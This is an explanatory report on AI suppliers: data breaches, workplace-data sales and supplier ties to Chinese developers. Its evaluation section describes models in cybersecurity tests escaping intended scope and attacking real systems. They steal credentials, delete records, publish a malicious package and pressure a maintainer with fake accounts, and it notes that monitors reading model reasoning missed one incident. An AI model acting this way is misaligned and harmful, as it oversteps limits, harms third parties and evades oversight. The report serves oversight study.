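The companies have not confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three. A former Uber driver sued Fireworks in a proposed class action on November 17, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026). The driver's claims are also unproven.

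The Uber case bears on Mercor's argument that its customers were mostly safe because they used their own platforms. Uber had built the environment that held its data, but Fireworks had credentials for it. Uber's alerts never went off, presumably because the credentials were valid. The attacker got in on October 7, a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse and two days before it warned Uber. A developer that keeps its annotation platform in-house therefore still depends on its supplier to protect the logins and report any theft quickly.

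A leak at Cursor also led to tampering. Credentials in the agents' records made it possible to alter an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and Cursor's marketplace served the altered version for about 11 hours. There is no public report of tampering at Mercor, but its published findings cover stolen data and don't establish whether the intruder could have edited labels or graders. A cautious customer would compare anything it received after March 24 with earlier copies.

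### One supplier, many developers

A breach at a shared supplier can expose several competing developers at once. A developer could reduce the damage from each breach by dividing its work among more suppliers, but it would suffer breaches more often. Suppose every supplier has a 5% chance of a breach each year. A developer that gives all its work to one supplier has a 5% chance of losing everything. If it divides the work equally among five, the chance of at least one breach rises to 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Each breach exposes only a fifth of the material, so the expected loss is the same.

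Dividing the work helps most when each piece reveals little on its own, and least when every supplier needs the same instructions, because a single breach then exposes the whole method. The calculation also assumes that breaches are independent, but the attack on LiteLLM could have taken credentials from five suppliers within the same 40 minutes if all five had installed the newest version on the morning of March 24.

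## Test environments left open to the internet in 2026

The failures at Scale and Mercor put customers' secrets at risk, while a fault at another supplier, Irregular, harmed outsiders in 2026. Irregular builds cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during these tests. The models were supposed to attack made-up companies on a closed network, but the test machines had live internet access. Most of the evidence comes from the developers' own reviews, and Anthropic has published far more than the other two.

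### Why a capture-the-flag test should be sealed

Before releasing a model, developers want to know how much it could help someone break into computers. In a capture-the-flag test, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to find secret information, the flag, hidden on another machine. It can use any method.

Developers usually run these tests without the filters that block hacking on their released models, because they want to measure what the underlying model can do. The model is therefore told to attack and has few restraints, which is safe only if it can't reach real systems. Good tests also contain realistic websites, names and passwords, so the model can't conclude that it has left the test just because a target looks real.

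Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. That is a reason to open a connection deliberately and monitor it, but in these tests Anthropic believed there was no connection.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Within two days, Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs, affecting three organizations. It was initially able to contact two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

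Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so spot checks would probably have missed them. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99^6) of including at least one of the six. Anthropic would have had to read about 39% of the runs for a 95% chance. Before July, it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had run, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

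Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. The model had trouble reaching the simulated company, so it found the real website and attacked it, obtaining credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real and then continued. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

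Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site through which the LiteLLM malware had spread in March. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into the company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

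The third model, an internal research model, couldn't reach its assigned target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application with well-known techniques. It later detected that the machine belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, inferred that the target was real, and stopped.

In July, Anthropic said this pattern was consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were too few to be sure. Its September experiments weakened that suggestion. When researchers restarted the internal model from points in its transcript, it usually kept attacking, so Anthropic now thinks the model may have stopped by luck.

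### Who was responsible for what

Anthropic and Irregular each controlled part of the test, and the incidents needed mistakes by both.

| Part of the test | Who handled it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anthropic | Said there was no internet access, and set no limits on where to look for the flag |
| Fictional company's name | Irregular | Matched a real domain in one scenario |
| Machines and network | Irregular | Had live internet access |
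| Checks before the test | Both | Neither tested every route to the internet |
| Monitoring | Both | Neither reviewed transcripts or network logs thoroughly enough to notice |

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Neither company has explained the misunderstanding in detail, but Irregular has promised a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations, which leaves little time to discover that a customer has understood the setup differently.

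Irregular normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company. It says that it missed this one through human error, that the real domain was not widely known, and that new domains appear all the time. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that these are different explanations. Irregular proposes to recheck names continuously, which would help more if someone registered the domain after Irregular designed the test than if the original search missed a domain already in use.

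The prompt probably made the problem worse, because a model told that it has no internet access is more likely to treat everything it reaches as part of the exercise. Anthropic now wants prompts to use the instruction "You should not access the internet" instead of the claim "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open.

The division of legal liability is unknown. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that the contracts are not public. The organizations that the models attacked had never agreed to take part. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

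### The disclosures by OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, and two days later Irregular warned OpenAI of a similar incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that a model had exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate the site. The model had been told, falsely, that it had no internet access. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data, though its audit was continuing.

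In the same week, it became public that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing. Meta confirmed the break-in to Fortune (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed person who said the model had also changed the company's internal systems, which Meta did not confirm. Irregular's spokesperson blamed the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as before, according to Shepparton News.

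The total number of incidents is unclear. Irregular says the public disclosures are "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. Those incidents shared the open connection, but Woodward told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Irregular has given no total, only a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. If it ran a million of them, there could have been almost 100 incidents.

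### Operational failure or bad conduct

Irregular said the events were not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This is accurate about how the models got online, since they used a connection that was already open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on the same point. But this doesn't excuse what the models did once they were online.

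In July, Anthropic also considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not act as its developer intends. It argued that the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September, it withdrew much of that argument and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It also wrote that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

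The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package, then had the model continue from that point many times. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real more often, rising from about 11% of runs to 88%. But it still took actions outside the test network in about 45% of runs, the same as before. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked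 for a simulated way to upload the package.

Another Claude model simulated the systems' responses in these reruns, and an AI grader classified the results, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Comparisons between the two versions are more reliable, because any grader bias should affect both similarly. Their results are hard to explain if the tested model's only problem was a false belief about where it was.

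An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also supports the case against the models. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and told them which networks were in scope. According to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 nonetheless submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found no resulting harm. AISI shares some of the blame because it had not told the agents what they were allowed to do on the open internet, but nobody had misled them about being connected.

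Other commentators focus on the supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the affair a problem in the "evaluation supply chain". One fault did affect three competing developers, much as a bad grader in a shared training environment could. But a shared supplier can't explain every such incident that summer, since Irregular wasn't involved in the Hugging Face break-in or AISI's tests.

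These readings are compatible. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the Irregular incidents however badly the models behaved, but a more careful model might also have done no harm with the connection open. A developer can check a connection in advance much more easily than it can predict how a model will behave over a run of 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic's pre-release tests had shown no sign of misbehavior this serious.

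### What a developer's own logs may not reveal

Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found the incident in August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and discovered another set of runs that had had internet access.

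Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including records from RL environments. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is strong evidence that such incidents were rare at Anthropic, but Claude did not review the other 98%, so the search would have missed any incident the first scan did not flag.

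A model's written reasoning can also mislead reviewers. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's arguments led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Network records don't depend on the model's explanations. US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected such records from the test environments and who was supposed to review them. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered. Irregular says logs from hacking tests are hard to monitor because ordinary security tools flag much of what the model is supposed to do. That is true of attacks, but any connection from a sealed test to an outside address is a fault, whatever the reason for it. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after its test began and contained the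 activity within about an hour.

A developer's logs also cover only its own models. Irregular could compare runs across its customers but has not published a comparison. Outsiders can check little of what the developers say. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript but withheld others to protect the victims.

METR could provide a more independent account. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. In October, it began giving a METR team broader access, similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). As of early December, METR doesn't seem to have published a report on the incidents. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a different document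 and is based solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Irregular doesn't seem to have published its promised white paper on safe testing either.

### New requirements for suppliers

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them by the end of August under new rules. Suppliers that test these models with reduced safeguards must verify before each test that the environment is isolated, state in the prompt what is in and out of scope, and monitor runs as they happen. They must also confirm that the task can be solved. Two of the first three incidents began when a model couldn't reach its intended target and searched for another.

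The rule about scope will probably help less in long runs. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets into the Mythos 5 transcript, the model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns if the reminder came at the end of the transcript, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. The original run had more than 1,800 actions.

OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access and monitoring with outside testers. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned how the company authorizes tests with reduced safeguards, a decision that is the developer's to make even when another company runs the machines.

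### From tests to training

The same mistakes could happen in RL environments, where broken tasks are also common. In April 2026, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking, impossible tasks and misconfiguration. Anthropic said its staff had been producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

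An open internet connection could do more lasting damage in training than in a test, because a grader that checked only whether the model submitted the correct flag would reward it for getting the flag by attacking an outside system.

Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests afterward, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organizations' simulated systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave as much. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments contributed to the real incidents, but has not found a definite cause. It has not said how many of the 80 environments came from suppliers.

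## Private data seen by annotators and sold in licensed datasets

Irregular's tests harmed outsiders because of mistakes, but suppliers also handle outsiders' private information in their ordinary work. Developers send users' chats, photos and recordings to annotators. They also buy emails and chat messages that employees wrote to colleagues. The people in this material often don't know a supplier has it.

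### Users' chats and recordings

OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the model's answers, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which is based on internal guides, Slack channels and the prompts themselves. A reviewer reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation, then summarizes what the user wants and critiques several possible answers. The reviewer doesn't see a username, but sometimes sees a "user memories summary" that describes what the person has used ChatGPT for in the past and, in some cases, where they may live. This means a reviewer can learn things the user never mentioned in that conversation.

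OpenAI may use chats from ordinary accounts to improve its models unless users turn this off in the settings. Some users whose prompts Cox saw had asked ChatGPT not to share the contents, so they probably didn't expect a human to read them. OpenAI said it first runs the chats through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Under the guides, reviewers must escalate any personal information they find, but by then they have already read it. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review.

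In 2022, MIT Technology Review obtained 15 images taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent its recordings to Scale AI for labeling, and annotators in Venezuela had shared the images in online groups. iRobot said the people recorded were employees or paid testers who had agreed in writing to send it video, but some testers later said they hadn't understood that people would look at the images. The company said it was ending its relationship with the provider responsible for the leak.

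In 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors rating conversations with Meta's chatbot, some of them working through Outlier, regularly saw users' names, phone numbers and intimate photos. Meta stated in its terms that people might review chats. It responded that it had strict policies on access to personal data and limited what contractors saw.

In early 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten interviewed annotators in Nairobi who labeled footage from Meta's smart glasses. The annotators described seeing bank cards and people undressing and using the bathroom. Meta said that contractors sometimes review what users share with its AI assistant, and that it filters the material first, for example by blurring faces. The annotators said the blurring sometimes failed. The footage can also show partners or guests who, unlike the wearer, have not accepted Meta's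 terms.

Annotators are known to have passed on private material in only one of the four cases, the Roomba case. In the other three, the evidence shows only that they could see it. A restricted workplace would have made the Roomba images harder to share, but annotators would still have seen them.

### How workplace records reach developers

Private data also moves the other way, when companies sell their records to developers. Agents need examples of how people do their jobs, and the public web has few. *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报, gives the example of an employee who can't log in to a website. The support ticket records the problem, a Slack conversation shows engineers working out the cause, an email gives the solution, and the code history contains the fix. Together, these records form a worked example for an agent or the basis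 of a task in an RL environment.

Many of these records come from startups that are closing. Forbes' *AI's New Training Data* describes how Shanna Johnson shut down the captioning company cielo24 and sold 13 years of its Slack messages, emails and work tickets through SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups wind down. SimpleClosure says it assesses what a company can sell, processes every dataset to remove personal information, and finds buyers among AI labs and builders of RL environments.

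Surge AI is one of the buyers. Nick Heiner, who leads its work on such environments, said one company's varied, in-depth Slack conversations can be more valuable than all of another's chats, emails and calendars, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026).

Some buyers approach companies directly. The software startup Warmly announced in June 2026 that HubSpot would acquire it. Eight days later, Mercor emailed Warmly's founder, Max Greenwald, and offered up to $300,000 to buy or license the company's internal chats, code records, documents and meeting transcripts. Greenwald refused this offer and several similar ones.

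In the largest known sale, an auction in August 2026, Google bid $10 million for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, which had stopped flying that May. Mercor was the runner-up at $7.5 million, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, which examined the court filings.

| Seller | Material | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keelan Miskell's crypto startup | Code | About $25,000 | Sold |
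| Keelan Miskell's crypto startup | Files and messages from Google, Notion, Figma and Slack | Probably about $15,000 | Payment pending in October 2026 |
| Warmly | Chats, code records, documents and meeting transcripts | Up to $300,000 | Refused |
| Spirit Airlines | 100 million emails, 500 million Teams records, code and business records | $10 million | Court approved in November 2026 |

Even if everything else in the archive were worthless, Spirit's emails and Teams records would have cost Google less than two cents each. Prices vary so much partly because nobody knows what the data is worth. Newsroom America notes that no company has published a test comparing training on real company data with the alternatives. Futurism's *Whale Fall* asks whether a company that went out of business is a good model for an agent meant to succeed in business.

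The trade is growing quickly. Protege, a broker that helps companies work out whether they can sell their internal data, handled at least $100 million in deals between January and mid-August 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Protege reported these figures itself. They measure deal value, so its own revenue is presumably smaller.

SimpleClosure's numbers are harder to interpret. In April 2026 it said it had processed nearly 100 deals in a year at $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*. But Futurism reports that founders were paid just over $1 million in total, which would put the average near the bottom of that range. By October SimpleClosure's new sales platform had handled more than 150 deals, and the company expected to have returned over $10 million to startups by the end of the year.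 Reaching that total would require much larger deals than before or many more of them.

Unnamed people told Bloomberg that SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has discussed buying customer and operational data from struggling or bankrupt startups (cited in Yildirim, 2026, *Elon Musk Reportedly Seeking Customer Data From Dead Startups to Train AI*). Customer records would raise a further privacy problem, because customers have even less reason than employees to expect a company to sell the messages they sent it.

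### Why removing names is not enough

Sellers usually promise to remove names and other identifying details, but the remaining details can together identify a person. Suppose a company with 400 employees sells its chat logs after replacing each name with a number. One message reads: "Person 41 in payroll can't finish the software migration because treatment starts on March 3."

| What the reader knows about Person 41 | Employees who fit |
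|---|---|
| Worked at the company | 400 |
| Worked in payroll | 8 |
| Worked on the software migration | 3 |
| Went on leave on March 3 | 1 |

The message reveals that Person 41 was having medical treatment, although it contains no name, address or diagnosis. A former colleague could recognize this person immediately, and a stranger might need only an online résumé that lists the job, the project and a gap in employment.

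If the seller replaces a person's name with the same label, such as "Person 41", in every message, anyone who identifies the person in one message has identified them in all the others. Someone who sent 20 messages a day for 250 working days a year would have written 20,000 in four years. The seller could use a new number in each message, but then an agent couldn't learn how one engineer followed a problem from the ticket to the repair, which is what the buyer is paying for.

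The Spirit agreement shows the same conflict. According to PPC Land, the August draft required a contractor to remove or transform identifying information "while preserving referential integrity across the data set", meaning that records about the same person, flight or invoice would still connect to each other. The contractor also had to certify that the result met California's legal standard for de-identified data, and a federal standard for any health information.

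In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board adopted guidelines that set a stricter test. Data might not count as anonymous if someone could draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from it, even without isolating that person's record or linking it to outside information. An archive that keeps its internal links could therefore pass California's test but fail the European one.

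Automatic removal also misses some names. If one in ten of Spirit's 600 million emails and Teams records contained a name, software that removed 99% of those names would still leave 600,000. That would be a good success rate for a tool that has to recognize nicknames, misspellings and names that are also city names.

Buyers usually promise not to try to identify people from whatever details remain in the data, as Google did for the Spirit data. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, that someone always finds a way to connect the data points once such a dataset has been copied, licensed or breached. Bhatnagar sells privacy tools, and "always" is too strong, but a thief would not be bound by Google's promise. The August draft also let Google pass the data to others who accepted the same terms,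 with no limit on how many times it could change hands.

Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer, saw a contradiction in Google's position. He wrote that Google was resisting orders in two competition cases to share search data with rivals, effectively arguing that truly anonymizing data is almost impossible. Airline emails are a different kind of data from search queries, but they are no easier to anonymize.

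### Whether a company may sell its employees' messages

American employers usually control the email and chat accounts they provide, and their policies often say that the company owns the messages. Bloomberg Government's *Will Companies Keep AI Models Fed With Employee Data?* concludes that little prevents employers from feeding employees' personal information to AI. A company that sells these messages can therefore argue that they are its own business records. Sellers also say that they remove personal information first. Founders of failed companies have an obvious reason to accept the money.

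A company that owns an archive of workplace messages does not necessarily have permission to reveal what other people wrote in it. Marc Rotenberg, founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, said of such messages: "It's not generic data. It's identifiable people." The archive also contains messages from customers, suppliers and lawyers who never worked for the company. Some of them may have shared information under a confidentiality agreement, which the company could break by selling the archive, even if it removed every name.

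Sellers of personal data are in a weaker legal position in Europe, where a company generally needs a legal basis for each use of that data. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models*, writes that a defunct company there can't sell data it never had a right to. Permission to store a support request, for example, doesn't automatically include permission to sell it for training.

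The Spirit sale tested these arguments in an American court. An investment banker for Spirit said in a filing that the data contained no personally identifiable information, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). But the asset list included payroll records, tax forms, and the human resources files of 175,658 employees, going back to 1986. The filings resolved this by requiring the contractor to de-identify everything before Google received it. Google told reporters it would receive no personal information, according to Captain Compliance's *Former Airline Employees Concerned About Personal Data After Google’s Purchase*.

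The sale excluded passengers' profiles, loyalty accounts and recorded calls. According to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*, the flight attendants' union objected that employees' data was far more confidential than customers' but received much less protection. The union asked the court to exclude all flight attendants' data. *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the union considered the deal's privacy protections inadequate for sensitive information. The deal's wording supported the union's complaint, because the main de-identification clause referred to information about a "consumer", a word that doesn't clearly cover an airline's staff.

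The court postponed its hearing, and 121 members of Congress criticized the sale. Google then agreed to exclude medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. It also accepted an independent reviewer, chosen in collaboration with the union. According to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, the reviewer must examine the contractor's estimate of the risk that someone could identify passengers or employees before the contractor may certify the data. The union conditionally withdrew its objection, and Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on November 17, 2026.

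Lane found that the procedures complied with data protection laws. Because the union had settled, Lane did not have to decide whether employees can stop an employer from selling their messages. The ruling is therefore a useful precedent for a sale with strong safeguards, but it gives weak support to a startup that runs its Slack archive through a name filter and sells it privately. Unlike the flight attendants, employees of a small startup usually have no union with lawyers and no public court hearing at which to object, and they may never learn of the sale.

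### Employees who sell their employers' files

In April 2026, Mercor was also offering to pay individuals for files from past jobs, including "4D physics scenes" with camera, depth and motion data, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *Mercor offers to buy people's past work materials to train AI* (Mishra, 2026). Confidentiality agreements or intellectual property law probably protect many such files. An animator who made a scene for a film studio can usually describe how to make one, but the studio is likely to own the file.

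Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. This argument is reasonable for general skills, but less so for a trade secret the employee has promised to keep. Foody said Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from former workplaces, but acknowledged that, given the company's size, it is possible that "there are things that happen".

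One Mercor advertisement sought a startup's co-founder or chief technology officer who could "authorize access" to a large codebase. This is safer than asking any employee for code, because the seller must have the authority to grant access. But a chief technology officer who can let a contractor see the code can't necessarily license it for training. Investors, a co-founder or a customer who paid for the software may also have rights in it.

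Data buyers have approached journalists too. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* describes a "data procurement worker" who contacted a reporter. A reporter may own their notes outright but have promised anonymity to the people quoted in them.

### What the buyer inherits

A buyer of secondhand records can inherit the seller's legal problems. Spirit's code, for example, may include components the airline licensed from other companies and had no right to resell. A bankruptcy sale normally removes creditors' claims on the assets, but it can't give the buyer rights the seller never had.

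The August draft of the Spirit agreement left most of this risk with Google. Spirit sold the data "as is" and promised only that it owned the assets and had authority to sell them. Even those two promises expired when the sale closed, although Google could still sue for fraud. Promises that lasted longer might have given Google little protection, because a company that is shutting down will soon have no money to pay damages. Buyers of data from failed startups face the same problem, unless a broker guarantees the sale.

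Trade secrets create a different risk because the buyer can receive information it doesn't want. If a developer buys an archive that contains a competitor's confidential price list, the competitor could later claim that the developer used the list. Code archives also often contain passwords and access keys. Many would stop working when the archive's original owner closed, but a key to one of that company's customers' systems could remain valid.

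The buyer also can't easily tell what someone has changed in the data. A founder who expects a lawsuit might delete awkward conversations before the sale, and a broker's software might remove the wrong words. Programmers can normally detect changes to old code because Git, the standard tool for recording a project's history, computes an identifier for every commit (a saved version of the project) from its contents, its author and the commit before it. Changing an old commit changes its identifier and those of all later commits. But replacing authors' names to protect their privacy also changes the identifiers, so the buyer can no longer check the history against identifiers published before the sale.

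An attacker could exploit this by planting documents in an archive that is about to be sold. The 250 poisoned documents that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments would be one in every 400,000 of Spirit's emails. The attacker would have to know that the archive was for sale and get the documents past the cleaning software, and the buyer would have to train on them in a suitable way. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack, and deleted or garbled records are much more likely.

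No court seems to have ruled in 2025 or 2026 that a supplier licensed workplace records to an AI developer without the right to do so. The lack of such rulings is weak evidence that the sales are lawful, because most are recent and private. The closest disputes involve other kinds of data or other ways of obtaining it. PPC Land reports that California's attorney general opposed the sale of Californians' genetic information in the bankruptcy of the DNA-testing company 23andMe, and that a lawsuit accuses Granola, the maker of meeting-notes software, of recording meetings without consent to train AI models.

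A developer that loses such a dispute after training can't easily remove what the model learned from the data, even if it deletes the dataset. It may have to retrain the model from a version saved before the data was used, or pay the rightful owner for permission to keep the model. Questioning a seller's rights therefore costs least before training, while the seller still has employees who remember where the data came from.

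## Suppliers that also serve rivals and Chinese developers

Forbes reported in August 2026 that some of the suppliers shared by the leading American AI developers also sell to Chinese developers. Politicians in Washington worry that these sales help Chinese companies build better models. American developers worry more narrowly that a shared supplier will pass their methods to a competitor, whether Chinese or American. There is good evidence of the sales, but very little about whether suppliers have also passed any customer's secrets to Chinese developers.

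### Who sells to Chinese developers

Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers together spend roughly $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, the figure came from two data-labeling entrepreneurs, who relied on market-size estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies. This secondhand estimate may be inaccurate, because the executives presumably knew what their own companies spent but had to guess at the rest, and because people who sell data may benefit if the market looks large.

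Forbes named four suppliers, and the reporting on them varies in detail.

| Supplier | Reported business with Chinese developers |
|---|---|
| Mercor | About 2% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026; has hired an engagement manager for the region |
| AfterQuery | At least $50 million in recurring revenue |
| Surge AI | No amount; reportedly sells RL environments to Moonshot and Z.ai |
| Turing | No amount |

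*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reports that none of the four responded to the New York Post's questions. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has since confirmed that the company has Chinese customers.

The detail about Surge comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which wrote in January 2026 that access to Surge's environments "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Dagher's *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (2026) quotes this as an example of what experts have "long speculated". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, also reported that American suppliers sell some RL environments to Chinese developers. But EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out that nobody has estimated how much of the $500 million pays for environments and how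 much for labels or written answers.

Figures for individual suppliers give a rough check on the total. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, including about $167 million in June. If its monthly revenue never fell in that period, it took in between $307 million and $501 million in the second quarter. Chinese customers would then have paid it $6 million to $10 million that quarter, or $25 million to $40 million at a yearly rate. Adding AfterQuery's minimum of $50 million brings the sum to as much as $90 million, which leaves more than $400 million for all other suppliers. That is about a quarter of the $1.7 billion in combined revenue last reported for Surge and Turing. Either one of those two sells a great deal in China, or many unnamed suppliers do, or the estimate is too high. AfterQuery could also account for more of the gap if its sales exceed the minimum.

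The trade is likely to grow. *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Osawa's November 2026 report for The Information, cites two people with knowledge of Mercor's plan to open an office in Asia in 2027 and win more customers there, including Chinese model developers. Tencent had already drawn up a request for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems, according to Roko's Basilisk. Cybersecurity and self-improving AI are among the subjects on which American developers guard their work most closely.

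### How one customer's knowledge could reach another

Suppliers normally sell the same RL environment to several developers unless a buyer pays extra for sole use. Reselling a task is a leak only if the supplier wrote it to one developer's confidential order. No such case is public, but suppliers have a financial incentive to do it, because a task can be expensive to build and a second copy costs almost nothing to sell. Dagher describes an evaluation suite for which Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days building simulated companies. At Mercor's average pay of $85 an hour, and assuming eight-hour days, their wages would come to between $0.9 million and $1.7 million.

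Reusing a rubric would be harder to notice. If a developer spent months working out 30 criteria for grading a medical summary, and the supplier reworded 25 of them for its next customer, the two documents would share no sentences. Even an honest expert who wrote the first rubric may repeat much of it from memory in the second, and any good doctor would choose many of the same criteria. Here, too, suppliers have the opportunity to transfer rubrics to a Chinese developer, but there is no published evidence that any has done so.

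The supplier's staff also learn what each customer finds hard. Dagher describes how developers run experiments, find what their model still can't do, and return to the supplier for data to fix it. An account manager who handles such requests for a year knows where that developer's model is weak and which remedies it bought more than once. The closest thing to evidence that such knowledge leaks is Scale AI's lawsuit over its customer strategy documents, but that alleged leak was to a competing supplier, Mercor, rather than to another developer.

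Some of what a supplier's staff learn from one customer will help later customers, even if everyone keeps their promises. If three American developers reject environments because the model can edit the tests, the supplier will stop building them that way, and the fourth customer will get a better product. Dagher argues that years of such corrections have concentrated know-how in a few firms, and cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. A Chinese developer that hires one of these companies benefits from corrections its competitors paid for. Confidentiality clauses can't fully prevent this, because general skill at building environments isn't any one customer's secret. American developers also benefit from one another's corrections in this way.

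### Tasks written with another developer's model

Suppliers increasingly use AI models in their own work, which creates a different kind of leak, in which the knowledge comes from the model rather than the customer. That knowledge can pass to another model through distillation, which means training on the first model's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. A supplier could provide similar outputs without a fraudulent account.

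A supplier might ask Claude to draft 1,000 accounting problems with worked solutions, pay accountants to correct them, and sell the set to a Chinese developer. If the buyer fine-tunes its model on the solutions, the model learns to imitate Claude's reasoning. Anthropic would see only an ordinary business customer using Claude and could not know who bought the set.

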